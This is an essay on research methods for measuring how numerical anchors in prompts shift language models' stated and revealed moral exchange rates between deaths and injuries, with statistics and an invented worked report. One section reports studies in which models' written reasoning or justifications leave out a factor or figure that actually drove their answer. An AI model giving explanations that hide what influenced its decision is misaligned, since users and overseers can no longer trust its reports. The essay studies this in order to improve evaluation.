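A test with only one anchor could give a very misleading result for the middle row. With the anchor of 500, reasoning moves the answer from 180 to 450, closer to the anchor, so it seems to make anchoring worse. With the anchor of 20, reasoning moves the answer from 60 to 150, further from the anchor, so it seems to reduce anchoring. Using both anchors but measuring in injuries rather than their logarithms is also misleading, because the linear index rises from 0.25 to 0.63.

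The negotiation results have the same structure, but the comparison is between models instead of settings. o1 had a higher baseline score than GPT-4o, but its score fell by almost the same amount when the buyer received no warning. QwQ had a higher baseline and a smaller fall than Qwen2.5.

If reasoning changes the control (unanchored) answer a lot, the same anchors are no longer at the same relative distances from it. An anchor of 500 is five times a control answer of 100 but only twice a control answer of 250. Since distance can affect an anchor's influence, the test is worth repeating with anchors scaled to the new control answer, which would be 50 and 1,250 in this example.

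Revealed rates need the same care, because *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that reasoning generally makes models' choices more consistent across runs. Suppose a model is indifferent between preventing one death and preventing 60 injuries after a low anchor, or 158 injuries after a high one, and it is offered the chance to prevent 97 injuries instead of one death. If its acceptance curve has a slope of 1.5, it accepts 67 percent of the time after the low anchor and 33 percent after the high one. If reasoning doubles the slope without moving the indifference points, it accepts 81 and 19 percent of the time. The anchor then changes far more choices, although its effect on the exchange rate is the same.

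Researchers can make the comparison more precise by running the same dilemmas with and without reasoning. Suppose six dilemmas have indices of 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.60 without reasoning, and 0.05, 0.20, 0.15, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.40 with it. The average reduction is 0.12. If the researcher calculates the change for each dilemma first, the 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from 0.04 to 0.20. Treating the two sets as unrelated gives an interval from −0.07 to 0.31, which includes zero.

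Asking a model to "think step by step" adds words to the prompt, and Cedro and colleagues found that small changes in wording can shift a model's prices considerably. Where a model has a reasoning setting, researchers can avoid this problem by changing that setting and leaving the prompt alone. They still have to record the tokens used, since Kraishan's results show that a model may reason more or less than requested.

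### Explanations that leave out the number

A model's written reasoning may not show whether an anchor influenced its answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant sentences to 500 school mathematics problems and asked GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to solve them step by step. For example, they added "A sign nearby displayed the number 72" to a problem whose answer was 71. Claude's written steps included a remark that the number was irrelevant in 58.8 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for GPT-4o. Yet the added sentence changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 1 percent of cases for each model.

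So a model that points out an irrelevant number isn't necessarily better at resisting it. The reverse inference is also unsafe. Five of each model's answers became wrong, and the number was flagged in the steps for one of Claude's and none of GPT-4o's. These are too few cases for a firm estimate.

A factor can also change a decision without appearing in the reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), researchers added one sentence about the applicant's religion to a loan application. When this changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, the model cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4 percent of the time. The added sentence contained no number, but an anchor could go unmentioned in the same way.

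The explanation a user sees may leave out a number that appears in the model's reasoning. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 played five experts estimating ransom payments after cyberattacks. The worksheet listed an average payment of $550,000 and the share of victims who paid, 30 percent. Four of the five experts started near $165,000, the product of the two figures, although the question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay. Three of them named $165,000 in their reasoning, but in their written justifications they mentioned only things like "modest increases". When the researchers clarified the question, all five started within 6 percent of $550,000. The $165,000 came from misreading relevant figures, not from an irrelevant anchor, but someone reading only the justifications could not have known that the experts had started there.

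## Designing and reporting an exchange rate that a number could have moved

Neither instructions nor extra reasoning reliably removes an anchor's effect. Anyone who publishes an exchange rate should therefore leave unnecessary numbers out of the prompt and measure the effect of the rest. Readers can use the same steps to judge a published rate.

### Numbers to remove and numbers to vary

The researcher starts by listing every number in the prompt, including those in the system prompt and the instructions for formatting the answer. The researcher can usually remove dates, room numbers and question numbers, and can replace a sample reply of "25" with "NN", as in Jhang's prompts.

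The most important number to remove is one that the researcher will later compare with the answer. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) shows the effect of leaving it in. Six models looked for grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English. Some prompts stated an exact number of errors, which Yang set two above or two below the true count. When the stated number was the higher of the two, a difference of four, two GPT and two Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors than with the lower one, but two Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one error when the prompt gave no number, but when the prompt said there were six, it reported six by adding five that weren't errors.

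Yang then used 83 passages to compare prompts that gave the true number of errors with prompts that gave no number. A score based only on the count rose by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a score that checked the corrections rose by 0.04. The prompt had supplied the answer to the first test without making the models much better at finding errors. Similarly, a researcher who mentions a transport department's official rate of 120 injuries per death can't treat a reply of 120 as evidence that the model shares the department's values.

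A model told that a text has "exactly" six errors may just be following the prompt, so Yang doesn't claim that the cause is anchoring. The Gemini models reported too few errors under every prompt, so their small shifts don't show that they are generally more robust.

If a number has to stay in the prompt, the researcher should vary it at random across runs. For instance, the prompt may need an upper limit if open answers run into the millions. Half of the runs could allow answers up to 1,000 and half up to 10,000. If the median is 100 with the first limit and 180 with the second, the report should give both. A price ladder can run from 5 to 80 injuries in some runs and from 40 to 640 in others. If the prompt contains past trades as examples, the researcher can rotate sets that imply low, medium and high rates. If the format requires a first offer, the researcher should vary that too.

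Varying the wording is also useful, but it can't reveal the effect of a number that appears in every version. *A Cue's Hidden Price* repeated its shopping test on GPT-4o with four phrasings of the task. The strongest claim about a product's popularity could offset a price premium of 16 to 25 percent, depending on the phrasing, and even a neutral sentence could offset 2 to 4.5 percent. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) averaged its measurements of models' values over five versions of each prompt and reported the standard deviation as a share of the mean, which was 9.3 percent for a questionnaire and 2.5 percent for decisions in scenarios. If all five versions had contained the same number, and that number had doubled every answer, these percentages would have been the same.

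### Earlier answers in the same conversation

Each question needs a new conversation, because a model's earlier answers otherwise become part of the prompt. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, measured how much this affects ratings. They asked models how they would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50, about winning or losing between 20 pence and £12 in a gamble. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano rated the amounts in three ways: each in a separate prompt, one at a time with the previous questions and answers copied into the prompt, and all 40 gains and losses in a single list.

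Marks and Vollberg fitted a curve in which the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power. A power of 1 means that ten times the money gets ten times the rating, while a power near 0 means that the amount hardly affects the rating. The table gives the power for gains and, in brackets, how many times higher the fitted rating is for a £10 win than for a £1 win.

| How the model rated the amounts | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 nano |
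|---|---|---|
| Each amount alone | 0.20 (1.6) | 0.16 (1.4) |
| Earlier answers in the prompt | 0.56 (3.6) | 0.34 (2.2) |
| All amounts in one list | 0.96 (9.1) | 0.98 (9.5) |

Someone who read Kimi's ratings as values would conclude that a £10 win is worth 1.6, 3.6 or 9.1 wins of £1, depending on what else was in the prompt. The list prompt told the models to treat every trial as separate and independent, but the ratings still became almost proportional to the money. That prompt also included sample ratings of 20, −15 and 8, which the prompts for single amounts did not. In 25 of 30 runs with the list, GPT-5 nano gave the amount in pounds, rounded, as its rating. Marks and Vollberg consider this a legitimate way to rate, but it means the straight line came largely from repeating the amount in the question.

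The condition with earlier answers is better evidence, because the model still rated one amount at a time. The history in that experiment included choices between gambles as well as ratings, but in a second experiment, about share prices, it contained only ratings, and the powers still rose from 0.26–0.43 to 0.52–0.68. Runs also differed more from one another with the history present, with some close to a straight line and others almost a step. These results concern two models' ratings of money, so they can't show how far earlier answers would shift a moral exchange rate.

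An earlier answer can influence the next one even if it contains no number. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) wrote "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked another question about the same subject. Across 22 open models, changing this word shifted the log odds of the second answer, towards the first answer for some pairs of questions and away from it for others. On a price ladder, accepting one offer could therefore make the model more or less likely to accept the next.

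Shuffling the questions is not enough. In *AMEL* (2026), three small models judged 21 items in one conversation. When the items alternated between likely yeses and likely noes, the bias didn't grow as the conversation went on, but the answers still shifted towards "no" overall. (The paper also reports a dramatic drift towards "no" in a fixed order. That order ran from clear yeses to clear noes, so accurate answers would have shown much the same drift.)

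Separate conversations make answers independent of one another, but not necessarily correct. A model may rate £10 barely above £1 because it sees each amount alone. A researcher who wants the model to compare several trades can show them together, provided that they vary the order and report that the trades appeared together.

### A second format and two kinds of spread

The researcher should then measure the rate again in another format, for example with a price ladder after an open question. If the stated rate is 100 and the revealed rate is 140, the researcher should report both, because their average of 120 would describe neither set of answers.

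Even a small change in a prompt's format can affect a model's answers. Jhang found that asking models to attach a weight to each of several candidate answers raised their average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. Using or ignoring the weights when averaging the same candidates changed the error by only about 0.05 points. The request itself had changed the answers, so ignoring the weights afterward could not undo its effect.

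A paper should report two ranges with its exchange rate. The first is the sampling error, calculated across dilemmas. Kapetanovic and colleagues calculated theirs across the 20 texts in their grading test, and even with 16,000 calls, the 95 percent interval for Claude 4.5 Sonnet's drop ran from 0.25 to 1.14 points. The second is the spread across anchors. If the control rate is 100 and suggestions of 20 and 500 move it to 60 and 180, the paper can report "100 injuries per death (95% interval 85–118; 60–180 after suggestions of 20 and 500)".

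More dilemmas would narrow the first range but not the second. The second range's width depends on which anchors the researcher picked, so it isn't a confidence interval, and the anchors have to be reported next to it. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) made a similar comparison for the effect of describing a risk as a possible gain or as a possible loss. It ran each version of a prompt three times, and answers differed much more between the two descriptions than between repeats of the same one.

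The report should also include the full prompts, the exact model version, the dates, the settings and the number of runs. Marks and Vollberg filled in GUIDE-LLM, a checklist that covers most of these details and whether each call was separate. They also kept the raw replies, which proved useful because their program took the last number in each reply as the rating. Grok 4.3 sometimes answered first and then explained, so the program recorded the wrong number in 25 of 2,400 trials. In 14 of those, the wrong number was within the permitted range, so a range check would have missed it.

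### Why comparisons between rates are not safe either

It is tempting to think that an anchor matters less when a study only compares rates, since every model saw the same prompt. Suppose that an anchor $A$ moves the control rate $C$ to an anchored rate $R$, with the log anchoring index as the weight $w$:

$$R = C^{\,1-w}A^{\,w}$$

With an anchor of 500, this formula gives:

| Control rates | Weights | Rates after the anchor | Ratio before | Ratio after |
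|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 150 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 190 and 243 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.2 and 0.6 | 138 and 263 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 100 and 150 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 263 and 191 | 1.50 | 0.73 |

In the first row, the anchor makes a real difference look smaller than it is. When both weights are the same, the anchor's value cancels out of the ratio, which becomes $(C_2/C_1)^{1-w}$. Here that is $1.5^{0.6}$, or 1.28, and it would be the same with an anchor of 20. Researchers can therefore detect the problem with a control condition but not by changing the anchor.

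In the second row, two models with identical control rates seem to differ by a factor of 1.9 only because one model's answers follow the anchor more closely. This false difference does depend on the anchor. With an anchor of 20, the rates would be 72 and 38, and the model that had the higher rate would have the lower one. A difference that changes direction between a low and a high anchor is a strong sign of unequal weights. In the third row, unequal weights reverse a real difference.

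Unequal weights are quite likely. *Anchors in the Machine* found that the strength of anchoring varied substantially across six open models, and in Yang's test the GPT and Claude models followed the stated number while the Gemini models' answers hardly moved. Two rates from the same model can also have different weights, because models tend to follow an anchor more when they are less certain. This could make a model appear to value lives in two countries differently.

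The formula is an assumption to check, and there is evidence against it. In the T-shirt experiment, the weight shrank as the suggested price became more extreme. Kapetanovic and colleagues found a threshold-like response, in which the presence of an earlier score mattered more than its size. If every suggestion, whatever its size, multiplied rates by 1.4, rates of 100 and 150 would become 140 and 210, and their ratio would still be 1.5.

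Testing four anchors is a reasonable way to check the formula. With a control rate of 100 and a weight of 0.4, it predicts medians of about 53, 76, 132 and 190 after anchors of 20, 50, 200 and 500. On logarithmic axes, these points lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.4. A threshold would instead produce a jump away from the control rate followed by a flat line. If the points don't fit the formula, nobody should use it to correct a published rate.

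### A worked report

Here is how a report on an invented result might look.

Researchers asked Model A how many serious injuries a safety programme would have to prevent to do as much good as preventing one death. They used 12 dilemmas and ran each version 50 times, starting a new conversation for every call. The control prompt contained no number except the one death. To measure the revealed rate, they made one offer per conversation, each with a number of injuries between 5 and 2,000.

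**Results.** The rates are medians across dilemmas, with 95 percent intervals for the control rates.

| Version | Stated rate | Log index | Revealed rate | Log index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 100 (85–118) | – | 140 (115–170) | – |
| Meeting in room 20 / room 500 | 98 / 104 | 0.02 | 138 / 143 | 0.01 |
| User suggests 20 / 500 | 62 / 175 | 0.32 | 110 / 175 | 0.14 |
| User suggests 20 / 500, with remedy | 66 / 168 | 0.29 | Not tested | – |

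In Kraishan's study, telling the model to restate every number before answering lowered the index by 0.03, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 0.09 to a rise of 0.03. Adding the same instruction to the control prompt gave a stated rate of 101. The instruction may do nothing, and at best it leaves most of the anchoring effect in place.

Another team has published a stated rate of 150 for Model B. Their prompt gave "500" as a sample reply, and they ran no control condition. If Model B's index for that sample were 0.25, a control rate of 100 would produce a stated rate of 150. Comparing the published rate with Model A's therefore doesn't show that Model B values preventing a death more highly than Model A does.

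Without a suggested figure, Model A's median exchange rate is about 100 injuries per death when it is asked for a number and about 140 when it chooses between programmes. A user's suggestion of 20 can lower the stated rate to 62, and a suggestion of 500 can raise it to 175. An irrelevant room number has little or no effect. These results apply to this version of the model and to dilemmas like the 12 tested.
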